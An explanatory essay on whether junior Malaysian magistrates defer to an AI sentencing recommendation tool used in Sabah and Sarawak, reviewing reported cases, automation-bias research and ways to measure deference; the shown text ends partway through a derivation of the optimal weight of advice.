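# Do junior judges and lawyers defer to AI sentencing recommendations?

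## The warning about young magistrates and how it can be tested

Since February 2020, magistrates in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak have passed some sentences after seeing an AI recommendation based on past sentences in similar cases. Malaysian magistrates are legally trained judicial officers of the lower courts, often early in their careers. In a Thomson Reuters Foundation article, *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice*, Chandran (2022) quoted Hamid Ismail, a Sabah defence lawyer, who said the AI "acts like a senior judge" and that young magistrates may "accept it without question". The High Court hears appeals from magistrates' sentences, but Ismail said many lawyers would not mount a challenge, and their clients could end up with overly harsh sentences.

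Ismail, a lawyer for nearly two decades, had raised the point in court two years earlier. He was defending Denis Modili, who had pleaded guilty to possessing 0.01 grams of methamphetamine, and objected when magistrate Jessica Ombou Kakayun proposed to consult the software. According to Malay Mail's *In a local first, Sabah court gives out sentence assisted by AI* (2020), he argued that using it breached the constitutional guarantees of personal liberty and equality before the law, and that a court should consider only the material the parties present. He conceded that the magistrate could ignore the recommendation, but New Straits Times' *Malaysian judiciary makes history, uses AI in sentencing* (2020) reported his fear that "it might affect the court's thinking in sentencing". By 2022 he had added that nobody had properly consulted the legal profession, that the Criminal Procedure Code does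 not provide for AI, and that software cannot exercise discretion over mitigating factors. The developer, a state government firm, said it had held consultations.

Ismail's own cases fit the warning only loosely. Chandran writes that the judge "followed" the recommendation for Ismail's client. But according to newspaper reports from February 2020, Ismail had asked for less than five months for Modili, the recommendation was 10 months, and Kakayun imposed 12. On the same day, she gave another of his clients the recommended nine months. If the appeal Chandran describes was Modili's, the judge exceeded the recommendation rather than followed it.

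The warning is a prediction by one lawyer with clients to defend, not a finding. Others in the same system are less worried. Purshotaman Puvanendran, also a criminal lawyer, welcomed the tool in July 2021 as a quick guide because judges keep their discretion (The Vibes, *Artificial intelligence in M'sian courts sends shivers*). The Chief Justice, Wan Ahmad Farid Wan Salleh, told reporters in December 2025 that magistrates in Sabah and Sarawak, who still use the tool, are "not bound" by it (Malay Mail, 2025). Neither remark really answers Ismail, because his claim is about how inexperienced people use their discretion, not whether they have it. There is little evidence on this from Malaysia. In the University of Sydney's *Exploring AI in criminal justice* (2025), a researcher starting a study of Malaysian judges and magistrates calls practitioners' views of the tool "a significant gap" in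 knowledge.

### Three kinds of tool

Most of the relevant research was done in other countries on other software, so it matters what each kind of software shows the judge.

A sentencing recommendation tool proposes a sentence or a range. Its output is in the same unit as the magistrate's decision (months of prison or the amount of a fine), so the magistrate can adopt it unchanged.

A risk assessment instrument, such as the American system COMPAS, scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss court. It does not measure what punishment the offence deserves. A judge who believes the score completely still has to turn it into a sentence. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out that sentencing ordinarily also depends on retribution and deterrence. A judge could therefore easily accept the score and still sentence exactly as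 before.

Language models that summarise a case file or draft a judgment usually don't give a number. Their influence would come from what the summary omits, or from draft reasons that look good enough to sign. Professional rules also treat them separately from the court's sentencing software. Blavatnik School of Government's *AI in Malaysian criminal justice* (2026) describes a Malaysian Bar circular of July 2025 that covers lawyers' own use of generative AI.

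Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk instruments have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and they find no sign that judges over-rely on them. This is decent evidence against the general idea that judges obey computers, but much weaker evidence against Ismail's warning about young magistrates. The studies are overwhelmingly American, and the instruments leave the sentence to the judge. The review also reports substantial gaps in knowledge about how responses vary between individual judges, and Ismail's warning is about that kind of variation.

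Evidence from other settings could also overstate how far magistrates would defer. Many laboratory experiments use tasks with a correct answer, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that people may be less willing to rely on algorithms when a task is subjective, as sentencing may seem to magistrates. But a beginner without a firm sense of the usual sentence has little to compare a recommendation with, and so may defer more. Experiments in which lay people predict reoffending will not show which effect is larger.

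### Automation bias and three measures of it

Ismail's fear has a technical name, automation bias, which means giving an automated recommendation more weight than its reliability warrants and checking less because it is there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as over-reliance on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (2025) traces the idea to Article 14(4)(b) of the European Union's AI Act, which deals with excessive reliance on the output of high-risk systems.

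Less checking was one of the tool's selling points. In *Artificial intelligence is helping courts in Sabah decide jail time*, Ker (2020) quotes David Wong, then the senior judge of Sabah and Sarawak, explaining that the magistrate no longer has to look up previous cases while listening to submissions. This saves time, but it also removes the step at which a magistrate might notice that the recommendation is out of line with those cases.

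*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) credits Mosier and colleagues with naming the bias and dividing it into two errors, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) defines. A commission error is following automated advice that is wrong, as when a magistrate imposes a recommended term that is double what comparable cases support. An omission error is missing something because the system did not flag it. The Chief Justice's example of what software may overlook is a person who steals to feed a hungry baby. A magistrate who sees an ordinary range for theft on the screen, and so never asks about the motive, has made an omission error even if nothing on the screen was false.

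Three measures turn up in discussions of deference, and people regularly take one for another.

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the decision matches the recommendation, whatever the reason. Chandran cites one such rate, from an analysis in which Malaysian judges followed the tool in a third of cases. Researchers as well as journalists can mistake agreement for deference. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) uses the label "automation bias" for the rate of agreement in its study of 48 non-experts, who granted or denied parole with and without AI recommendations. But a person can agree with a recommendation because it is right, or because they reached the same view independently.

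Suppose that judges without the tool would match its recommendation in 65 of 100 cases, and that judges who see the recommendation match it in 70. The 70% agreement rate overstates deference, because most of those decisions would have matched anyway. The net shift is five percentage points, equivalent to one in seven of the 35 cases in which the tool could have changed the outcome towards its recommendation. That net shift could also be the result of 12 decisions moving towards the recommendation and seven moving away from it.

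This subtraction requires the 65. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) represents this quantity as each judge's default decision, the one the judge would reach about a defendant without seeing an algorithmic score. Researchers find it either by asking people to decide before showing them the advice or by comparing people who have the advice with a control group who do not. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses both methods, depending on the design of the study it reanalyses. Where it has first decisions, it counts only the cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed, because the other cases do not clearly signal reliance (*Knowing About Knowing*, 2023). The share of initial disagreements in which the person then adopts the advice is often called the switch fraction.

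Prison terms are quantities, and a magistrate can move part of the way. For that, researchers use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which people shift their answer towards the advice on a continuous scale:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a magistrate would give 6 months, the tool recommends 10, and the magistrate then imposes 9. The weight of advice is (9 − 6) / (10 − 6) = 0.75, which means the magistrate moved three quarters of the way to the recommendation. A value of 0 means no movement, and 1 means full adoption. A negative value means the person moved away from the advice, and a value above 1 means they went past it. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the formula then divides by zero.

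A court file would record this nine-month sentence as an override, meaning a departure from the recommendation. Agreement rates can therefore hide influence as well as exaggerate it. Modili's 12-month sentence, against a recommended 10, looks like an independent decision and may have been one. If Kakayun had 12 months in mind before she saw the recommendation, the weight of advice is 0. If she had 14 in mind, it is 0.5. If she had eight in mind, it is 2, and the recommendation may have helped to push the sentence up. The newspapers did not report her initial figure, so the case is not evidence for or against deference.

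Over-reliance, the third measure, means following wrong advice when the person could have known it was wrong. A magistrate who gives the advice a weight of 0.75 is not over-relying on it if their first estimate was poor and the tool was sound. To see how the measures differ, suppose that six months is the correct sentence and the tool wrongly recommends 10 months.

| Magistrate | First estimate | Sentence | Matches the tool? | Weight of advice | Over-reliance? |
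|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | Yes | Undefined | Disputed |
| B | 6 | 10 | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| C | 6 | 9 | No | 0.75 | Yes, in part |
| D | 6 | 6 | No | 0 | No |

Raees and Papangelis (2026), who reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found that researchers disagree about whether people like Magistrate A have over-relied on advice. The older approach counts anyone who ends up agreeing with wrong advice, including A. A newer approach leaves A out, because A had already made the mistake before the advice arrived. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes the strictest version, which counts only cases where wrong advice overturned a correct first judgment. The stricter count suits Ismail's purposes better, because his complaint is that the tool changes what magistrates do, and A would have given 10 months anyway.

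### Deciding when a recommendation is wrong

The table assumed that six months was the correct sentence, which no court can observe. A court can check a prediction that a defendant will miss a court date, at least if the judge releases the defendant, but it can't check in the same way whether ten months is right for a trace of methamphetamine. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose to review risk instruments partly because legal correctness is so much harder to measure. Researchers looking for over-reliance in sentencing therefore have to choose a proxy for error.

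Malaysian cases show how little an appeal, the natural test, can reveal about whether a magistrate deferred to the tool. The Blavatnik School of Government reports that the High Court reduced Modili's sentence without explanation. The court may have thought 10 months too long, objected only to the extra two, or had some unrelated reason. In a 2025 case, the High Court at Sandakan upheld a 10-month sentence that matched the tool's recommendation, finding that the magistrate had applied the relevant principles and weighed the relevant considerations. That clears the magistrate of legal error, but it doesn't establish that a magistrate without the tool would have chosen 10 months.

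A worse problem with appeals is that they happen only when somebody brings one, and the second half of Ismail's warning is that lawyers often won't. If he is right about the lawyers, magistrates could defer to the AI and the appeal record would still look reassuring, because nobody had objected.

A sentencing guideline can also serve as the standard, with any sentence outside the range counting as an error. This works if the guideline has a separate origin. It fails if the range comes from the same past sentences as the recommendation, because then the tool is correct by construction. (In Peninsular Malaysia the software's official name is "AI-Assisted Sentencing Guidelines", which hardly helps.)

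The cleanest substitute is an error that researchers plant. They give everyone the same case file, attach a sound recommendation to some copies and a distorted one to others, and compare the sentences. If the copies are assigned at random, a systematic difference comes from the recommendation. These experiments are less realistic than court because the sentences have no real consequences and the participants are seldom judges. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers.

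Testing the claim about lawyers requires comparing how often they contest a harsh sentence that a recommendation supports with how often they contest an equally harsh one that a magistrate reached alone. Counting appeals would miss any effect on guilty pleas. Wong said in 2020 that the accused had heard the likely sentence before deciding whether to maintain his guilty plea. A lawyer who takes the recommended term as the usual sentence may advise on the plea accordingly.

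The warning about young magistrates would be confirmed if wrong recommendations led juniors into more additional mistakes than seniors, compared with what each group would do unaided. Suppose a planted recommendation of 10 months is clearly too high, and 40 of 100 junior magistrates impose it, compared with 20 of 100 seniors. If 30 juniors and 10 seniors would have imposed 10 months without the tool, the recommendation has added 10 to each group, and the gap between them reflects the juniors' lack of sentencing experience. If the unaided figures were instead 15 and 10, the recommendation has added 25 juniors and 10 seniors, which would support Ismail's warning. A good test would also include sound recommendations, since juniors who follow those more readily than seniors may be getting useful help, and the harm comes from following bad ones just as readily.

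## Court records from Malaysia, where the warning arose

Sarawak Information Systems, a state government firm, built the tool with the Malaysian judiciary, using sentences that courts in Sabah and Sarawak passed between 2014 and 2019. It runs inside the two states' electronic case system. It came into use in Kota Kinabalu, the capital of Sabah, in February 2020 and at that point covered two offences. The Star listed them as drug possession under section 12(2) of the Dangerous Drugs Act and rape under section 376 of the Penal Code.

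### What the magistrate enters and what comes back

The Sun's *Sabah court uses AI to sentence drug offenders* describes the first hearing. Christopher Divingson Moinol, 26 and unemployed, pleaded guilty to possessing 0.16 grams of methamphetamine. The maximum penalty was five years in prison, a fine of RM100,000, or both. Ismail, who represented him free of charge, asked for a good-behaviour bond. The prosecution wanted prison as a deterrent, because the offence was rampant in Sabah.

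After hearing both sides, magistrate Jessica Ombou Kakayun opened the program on the court's computers and a huge screen. She entered the weight of the drug and Moinol's age, occupation, marital status and previous convictions. The program recommended nine months in prison, with an estimated probability of 52.56%. Kakayun asked Moinol whether he maintained his guilty plea, and he did. She then invited the lawyers to respond. Both stood by what they had already said, and she sentenced him to nine months.

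So the defence could contest the number, but only on the spot. New Straits Times reported that when Ismail objected to the tool in Modili's case later that day, Kakayun replied that the AI would use data based on both sides' arguments. But in Moinol's case, the tool could have received little of Ismail's argument. He had said that a bond was in the spirit of restorative justice and would ease prison crowding, and none of the details Kakayun entered covers either point. A magistrate who adopts the recommendation without weighing such arguments separately is ignoring them.

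Accounts of the inputs differ slightly. Blavatnik School of Government's *Malaysia* (2026) adds nationality to the list. Liew's *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing*, based on an interview with Abang Iskandar Abang Hashim, then Chief Judge of the two states, also adds gender. It lists "past acquittals" where the other accounts list previous convictions. This is probably a slip, though counting an acquittal against somebody would be alarming. According to Chandran, the developer said it had removed race from the inputs.

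It is less clear what the 52.56% measures. Khong and Ho (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Malaysian Courts*, a commentary on the Modili judgment, had to hypothesise how the system works. They describe two standard methods. Linear regression can predict a quantity, such as months in prison, from a weighted sum of the inputs, and logistic regression can estimate the probability of an outcome, such as prison rather than a fine. Simon Siah, a Sarawak lawyer, told The Star (*Justice backed by AI*, 2022) that the tool shows whether past cases lean towards imprisonment or a fine, and then how long the terms or how large the fines were. His description would fit a combination of the two methods.

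The newspaper reports don't make clear what the 52.56% measured. It could be the estimated chance of prison or how common sentences of around nine months were. If it was the chance of prison, the tool rated prison only slightly more likely than a fine for Moinol, and a magistrate who read "nine months" as a senior colleague's considered view would be giving the recommendation too much weight.

### The Peninsular trial and present use

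On 22 July 2021, the Chief Registrar of the Federal Court announced that magistrates in Peninsular Malaysia and judges in its Sessions Courts, the tier above magistrates' courts, would also get the tool, "only as a quick guide and reference" (The Star, *AI sentencing guideline to be implemented this month in the peninsula*, 2021). According to The Vibes, courts in Kuala Lumpur and Shah Alam started the next day with 20 offences, including assault, theft and traffic violations. The plan was to cover 30 offences between August and December, and the other offences recorded in the courts' electronic system by April 2022.

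The Blavatnik School of Government notes that the recommendations used in peninsular Malaysia came from sentencing patterns in Sabah and Sarawak. A Kuala Lumpur magistrate who followed one was therefore applying another region's sentencing practice, which might not suit local conditions.

Sources disagree about whether peninsular courts adopted the tools after the trials ended in April 2022. That June, The Star described peninsular use as still in the pipeline. When the University of Sydney announced its interview study in June 2025, it wrote that the tools were "now being gradually introduced" across the Peninsula. But in December 2025 the Chief Justice told reporters, including Malay Mail, that the judiciary was still exploring AI sentencing guidelines there, while magistrates and Sessions Court judges in Sabah and Sarawak were already using them. The Chief Justice's statement is the better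 guide because it is more recent and he runs the courts. It also fits the Blavatnik School's July 2026 list of cases, in which the only peninsular case dates from 2021.

The Chief Justice has since turned to a different kind of AI, which writes legal submissions. Malaysiakini's *司法机关将发AI新实务指示，规范律师法庭官员使用* (2026) reports that he plans to issue a practice direction on how lawyers and court officers use AI, because some AI-written submissions were persuasive but wrong. Judges already have their own guide on AI.

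### The officials' case and the lawyers' objections

Officials promoted the tool as a way to make sentencing consistent. David Wong, then the senior judge of the two states, told Malay Mail in 2020 that people in every jurisdiction complain of one offender getting a year and another a fine, and said he could "assure" the public of consistency. Abang Iskandar also argued that the tool was faster, telling Liew that reading the past cases lawyers submit takes at least an hour, while the tool takes a few minutes. Both stressed that the recommendation does not bind the judge.

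These promises are in tension. A recommendation can make sentences more consistent only if magistrates who would have sentenced higher or lower move towards it. If they all used their discretion exactly as before, the tool would save some reading time but the disparities would remain. The officials wanted some movement towards the recommendation, but Ismail complained that young magistrates would move without thinking.

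The Star asked Roger Chin, another Sabah lawyer, about claims that junior judges would rely on the tool more than on their own judgment. He didn't dispute the claims, and said there was nothing wrong with that because following the data is better than acting on "gut feeling or personal bias". His reply is reasonable if the past sentences were sound, but if courts sentenced possession too harshly between 2014 and 2019, a junior magistrate who follows the tool will consistently do the same.

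Purshotaman Puvanendran, the criminal lawyer who welcomed the tool in 2021, told The Vibes that it is no different from a prosecutor telling the court about sentencing trends. But a defence lawyer can look up a case the prosecutor cites and argue that it involved a worse offence, whereas in June 2022 lawyers had no access to the sentencing system. Foong Cheng Leong, who co-chaired a Bar Council committee on intellectual property, wanted Parliament to amend the Criminal Procedure Code so that lawyers and defendants could see the recommended sentence before going to court. That would help with the second half of Ismail's warning, because lawyers could then prepare an argument against the recommendation.

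Chandran reports that when courts in Kuala Lumpur began using the tool in mid-2021, the Bar Council complained that it was "not given guidelines at all" and had no opportunity to gather feedback from criminal lawyers. By mid-2022 the Malaysian Bar had softened somewhat. Its president, Karen Cheah Yee Lynn, told The Star that the Bar was open to the tool as a guideline if there were sufficient safeguards and no loss of access to justice. She wanted developers to consult lawyers and civil organisations, and to correct faults quickly.

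Sabah's lawyers have a separate professional regime, and accounts differ on whether the courts consulted them. Chin said the courts had done so beforehand and that few of them opposed the tool. Ismail said there had been no proper consultation. Both could be right if the courts consulted representatives of the profession but most practitioners heard nothing about it.

### The Khazanah analysis

The only figure for how often Malaysian judges follow the tool comes from the Khazanah Research Institute, a policy think tank that published a report on it in 2020. According to Chandran, the institute analysed cases in Sabah and Sarawak and found that judges had followed the recommendation in a third of them. In other cases judges gave lower sentences because of mitigating factors, or higher ones because the suggested sentence would not be a "strong enough deterrent". The institute also thought that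 five years of past cases was a limited basis for the algorithm, and warned that removing race did not make the system perfect.

On its face, this is the best evidence against Ismail, because judges who depart from recommendations two times out of three, and give reasons, are not accepting them without question.

The figure's precision depends on the number of cases, which Chandran's article does not give. If the institute looked at nine cases and judges followed the tool in three, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of underlying rates that fit the result) would be about 12% to 65%. With 30 out of 90, it would be about 24% to 44%. The tool was new in 2020 and covered two offences, so a small number of cases would not be surprising.

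The article also doesn't explain what counted as following a recommendation. If the tool recommended 10 months and the judge imposed 11, that could be a departure or a near match. Whether an agreement rate of a third is high or low depends on how often judges would have matched the tool's recommendations without seeing them.

The figure also mixes two levels of court. Magistrates handle minor drug possession, while Sessions Court judges try rape cases. The same combined rate could result from judges often departing from the recommendations while magistrates mostly followed them, or from the reverse.

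### Four reported cases

The newspapers and the Blavatnik School of Government between them describe four cases in enough detail to compare the recommendation with the sentence.

| Case | Offence | Recommendation | Magistrate's sentence | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moinol, Kota Kinabalu, 2020 | Possessing 0.16 g of methamphetamine | 9 months | 9 months | Unclear |
| *Denis v Public Prosecutor* (Modili), Kota Kinabalu, 2020 | Possessing 0.01 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 12 months | Reduced, no reasons given |
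| *Public Prosecutor v Adrian Kheung Peng Yin*, Kuala Lumpur, 2021 | Voluntarily causing hurt | Fine of RM800 to RM1,000 | Fine of RM1,800 | None reported |
| *Sukerdi bin Damit*, Sandakan, appeal decided 2025 | Possessing 0.07 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 10 months | Upheld |

*Denis* has become the standard example of a magistrate rejecting an AI sentencing recommendation. The Sun reported that Harmindar, the chair of Malaysia's Criminal Law Review Committee, cited it at a law forum in 2025 to show that human judgment must prevail. It is an awkward example because Kakayun went above the recommended 10 months, to send "a clear message" to offenders and would-be offenders, and the High Court then reduced the sentence. Her reason is also odd. The judges whose sentences trained the tool presumably considered deterrence too, so the 10 months may already have reflected it, and she may have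 counted it twice.

*Adrian Kheung* is better evidence of independence. The magistrate set the fine 80% above the top of the recommended range, which would be unlikely if they treated the tool as a superior. But this is only one case, from the first months of the Kuala Lumpur trial.

In *Sukerdi*, the Sandakan appeal mentioned earlier, the defence argued that the AI-recommended 10 months was excessive, so at least one defendant besides Ismail's clients has challenged such a sentence. The High Court upheld it without settling whether the recommendation had changed the magistrate's mind, and the other drug cases give a reason to doubt that it had. The tool recommended nine months for 0.16 grams and 10 months for both 0.07 and 0.01 grams. Modili's recommended sentence was longer than Moinol's for a sixteenth of the drug, perhaps because Modili was already serving eight months for taking drugs.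 Three cases are too few to establish a usual sentence. But if Sabah courts usually gave nine or 10 months for trace amounts, a magistrate who knew local practice could easily have reached 10 months without the tool.

### Which client did Ismail mean?

Chandran's statement that the judge "followed" the recommendation for Ismail's client fits Moinol's case, not *Denis*. The offence there was minor drug possession, and Moinol received exactly the sentence the tool recommended. But the appeal Ismail announced to the press that day was Modili's, and the High Court is known to have reduced Modili's sentence.

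Ismail may also have appealed for Moinol without newspaper coverage. Or the client may have been Modili, with "followed" loosely describing a magistrate who consulted the tool and imposed prison, as it recommended. The word is Chandran's, not a quotation from Ismail, which makes a loose paraphrase more likely. The client could also be a third man. Nothing published so far identifies him, so Chandran's statement should not count as a fifth case or as proof that the magistrate in *Denis* deferred.

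### Why the record cannot settle the question

Of the four sentences, two match the tool's recommendation and two exceed it. None is lower, although the Khazanah analysis found that some judges did go lower. With so few cases this could be chance, but the known cases are also not a fair sample. Magistrates have more reason to write an explanation when they depart from a recommendation than when they follow it without objection from the defence, and departures make better stories for newspapers and conference speeches. If young magistrates were routinely accepting recommendations without comment, those cases would be missing from the sample.

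The early cases were also unusual. The Sun reports that Wong and the Chief Justice of Malaysia were among the judges, prosecutors and lawyers who watched Kakayun use the tool for the first time. With the tool's sponsors in the room, a magistrate might feel pressure to follow it, or to show the independence the sponsors had promised. Kakayun's sentence matched the tool's recommendation in one case and departed from it in the other, so her two decisions don't favour either possibility. They are also weak evidence of how magistrates use the tool six years later, on an ordinary day with a full list of cases and no audience.

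Most importantly for Ismail's warning, the accounts of these cases do not give the magistrates' years of service, and Chandran does not break down the Khazanah figure by seniority. Even a reliable agreement rate for all judges could hide a group of junior judges who nearly always follow the AI's recommendation.

The courts could test this with their own records. The tool is part of their electronic case system, so they should be able to recover the recommendation and the sentence for each case, and they know when each magistrate was appointed. They could also run the tool on cases sentenced shortly before February 2020 that the developer did not use to build it, and measure how often magistrates reached the recommended sentence without having seen it. If that rate then rose much more among new magistrates than among experienced ones with similar cases, this would support Ismail's concern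 that juniors move towards the tool more. Researchers would still need an independent standard for the right sentence to show that juniors also follow the tool when it is wrong.

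## Why a judge might defer, and when deferring is a mistake

A magistrate might impose a recommended sentence because checking it takes time, because it seems authoritative, or because departing from it is risky. One who never checked the recommendation would probably reconsider after seeing contrary cases, but one who fears blame might impose it despite already suspecting that it is wrong. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" can obscure such differences and lead to ineffective remedies. Organisations tend to respond with training or new procedures, which don't address every cause.

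### Saved effort and missing checks

In 1996, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka defined automation bias as using automated cues as a shortcut instead of searching and thinking vigilantly. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023) report in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* that researchers still widely use this definition. Magistrates can use the Sabah tool as such a shortcut by adopting its recommended term without searching for comparable cases.

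*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates operated a flight simulator, half of them with an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong instructions on six others. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it overlooked 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although Skitka had told them that the gauges were always right and the aid was not. They still responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 compared with 84, because the aid was usually right. A sentencing tool could likewise improve sentences on average and still cause mistakes that magistrates would not have made alone.

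The students who followed wrong instructions might not have looked at the gauges, or might have looked and believed the computer anyway. To separate these explanations, Skitka asked 70 other students to imagine being a pilot whose computer reports a fire in one engine while the gauges show the other engine failing. The students were told how reliable each source was. Across 18 versions of the problem, they generally chose the more reliable source. Some leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges, but there was no overall preference for the computer. Scenarios about a car and a nuclear power plant also showed no general preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people follow bad automated advice mainly because they fail to check it, not because they check it and then discount what they find.

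This suggests that a magistrate who saw the comparable cases beside the recommended 10 months might handle a conflict sensibly. But a court has no gauge that is always right, and reading the cases takes time. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. Kazim and Tomlinson add that the bias can arise even with a single task, especially if the output is hard to verify. A magistrate with a long list of cases has both competing tasks and output that is hard to verify. Kazim and Tomlinson also note that people under a heavy mental load may over-rely on a system they don't much trust, so being sceptical about AI gives a magistrate only limited protection.

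People may check a recommendation more carefully when missing an error would have serious consequences. Errors in minor cases could therefore be the least likely to be caught. A court that hears several small drug cases every day may see one as routine, even though the defendant could go to prison for 10 months.

### Authority

Ismail's comparison with a senior judge explains deference as a social response. A magistrate who works in a hierarchy sees the number as the view of somebody who knows better, and revises their own view accordingly. Language models could strengthen this impression by writing like judges. Paar (2026), in *404 Justice Not Found*, observes that AI can present facts, summarise evidence and state the law as a judge does, but challenges scholars who think it should therefore judge people. A tool that returns only "nine months" can't impress anyone with judicial prose, so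 its authority would have to come from the court that installed it and the senior judges who promoted it.

Some evidence suggests that people don't defer to advice just because it comes from a computer. Kazim and Tomlinson describe three Dutch studies by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, in which a total of 2,854 participants decided whether to renew teachers' contracts. Each participant saw a written evaluation and a numerical prediction of the teacher's performance. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. People did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the studies. Civil servants, who took part in the third study, followed the algorithm less. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this to a recent scandal over the Dutch tax authority's use of an algorithm to flag childcare benefit applicants.

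But we can't tell from these studies how much participants deferred to either source, because everyone saw a number. A magistrate who gives a sentencing tool exactly the weight they would give a human expert could still be doing what Ismail fears. Judges deferred to other people's recommendations long before they had software. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study of judges who said they weighed many factors when setting bail but seemed to rely almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation.

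The Dutch studies also found that people followed a low score more readily when it fitted a negative ethnic stereotype. A magistrate might therefore accept the tool's score without question when it confirms a prejudice and override it when it doesn't, a pattern that an overall agreement rate would not show.

In experiments that Kazim and Tomlinson review, people started by trusting an automated aid and lost trust after seeing it make mistakes. They even became suspicious of reliable aids. But a magistrate who follows a recommendation of nine months when the sentence should have been six won't be shown the mistake unless a lawyer appeals, so the magistrate's initial trust could last for years.

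### Workload and blame

A magistrate can also follow a recommendation without believing it is right. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models a decision-maker who faces an extra personal penalty for mistakes made when departing from advice, for example because departures trigger audits or a backlash.

A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose a magistrate must choose between the recommended 10 months and the six months they think is right, and let p be their probability that six is right. Any wrong sentence costs the magistrate c in criticism or regret. A wrong sentence that departs from the tool costs an additional b. Departing is then worthwhile only if

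(1 − p)(c + b) < pc, which means p > (c + b) / (2c + b).

If departing from the recommendation brings no extra blame, b is 0 and the magistrate departs whenever they are more than 50% sure their own sentence is right. If departing makes a mistake twice as bad for them, b equals c and the threshold rises to two thirds. A magistrate who is 60% sure that six months is right will then impose the recommended 10. Teaching this magistrate about automation bias would not help, because they have judged the case well and are deferring to protect themselves from blame.

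American bail decisions offer some support for this mechanism. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared cases with and without recommendations, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright interprets this as evidence that a recommendation reduces the judge's liability for a mistake. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and that their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Judges' trust in an algorithm is unlikely to change that much around an election, so fear of blame is a better explanation.

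These findings don't transfer easily to Malaysian magistrates. Bail judges can be embarrassed when a defendant they release commits a violent crime, but an overlong sentence produces no comparable event. Any blame would have to come from an appeal or from senior colleagues. A young magistrate who knew only about the two Sabah appeals described earlier might decide that following the tool is safer, because the High Court reduced Modili's sentence, which had exceeded the recommendation, and upheld Sukerdi's, which had matched it. Two cases are too few to show that the High Court punishes departures from the recommendation.

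Court rules can have a similar effect. If a magistrate must write reasons for departing from a recommendation but not for following it, departing takes more time and gives the losing side written reasons to challenge. A magistrate with a long list of cases may depart only from the worst recommendations and follow moderately bad ones.

Judges can also agree with a tool because of workload or concern about blame, without deferring to it. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, describes judges selectively citing risk scores to justify punitive pretrial decisions. When a judge decides to be harsh and then cites a high score as justification, the court file looks the same as it would if the score had changed the judge's mind.

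### How the tool differs from a senior judge

A senior judge who recommends 10 months can explain that the last offender had previous convictions and had ignored a warning. A junior colleague can reply that neither is true of this defendant. Lawyers call this distinguishing a case, and it requires knowing the reasons for the earlier sentence. In Moinol's case, the Sabah tool returned nine months and a percentage, without reasons the magistrate could distinguish. A senior judge also has to answer for their view, whereas the tool's number summarises the sentences other judges gave other people, and nobody who contributed to it considered Moinol's case.

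A tool that summarizes many sentences has one advantage over a senior judge, though, because it averages out some of the personal habits and bad days of individual judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues in which a model trained only to predict judges' decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges did. A plausible reason is that the model copied what the judges had in common and left out their inconsistency. But averaging can't remove a mistake that most judges share.

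Judges also have a legal reason to consult past sentences, because courts are supposed to treat like cases alike. A magistrate who has sentenced only a few drug offenders doesn't know what other courts usually do. Finding out is part of the job, and moving towards the usual sentence can be a proper response. But it can be hard to decide which cases are alike. Software compares cases on the details somebody has entered, such as drug weight, age and occupation. Two defendants could match on all of these even though one carried the drug under threat, and it would be unfair to give them the same sentence.

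English administrative law similarly distinguishes between consulting a system and letting it decide. Kazim and Tomlinson argue that an official who follows an automated prompt without reflection may unlawfully fetter their own discretion. Relying on the prompt and overlooking a relevant fact could be a separate legal error, and one that is easier to prove, because the claimant can point to the missing fact without showing why the official missed it. Their argument concerns government officials rather than sentencing, and in 2023 courts had yet to apply these principles to automation bias. But a defence lawyer could similarly argue on appeal that the magistrate ignored the threat, and would not have to prove that the software caused the mistake.

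### When following is the best estimate

Even a large movement towards the tool can be rational. Imagine, purely as an illustration, that every case has a correct sentence, and that the judge and the tool both estimate it. Their estimates are right on average, and their errors are independent. Call the judge's typical error σ_J and the tool's σ_T (both are standard deviations, in months). If the judge gives the tool weight w, the final sentence is

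w × recommendation + (1 − w) × judge's own estimate.

The expected squared error is w²σ_T² + (1 − w)²σ_J². Setting its derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

w = σ_J² / (σ_J² + σ_T²).

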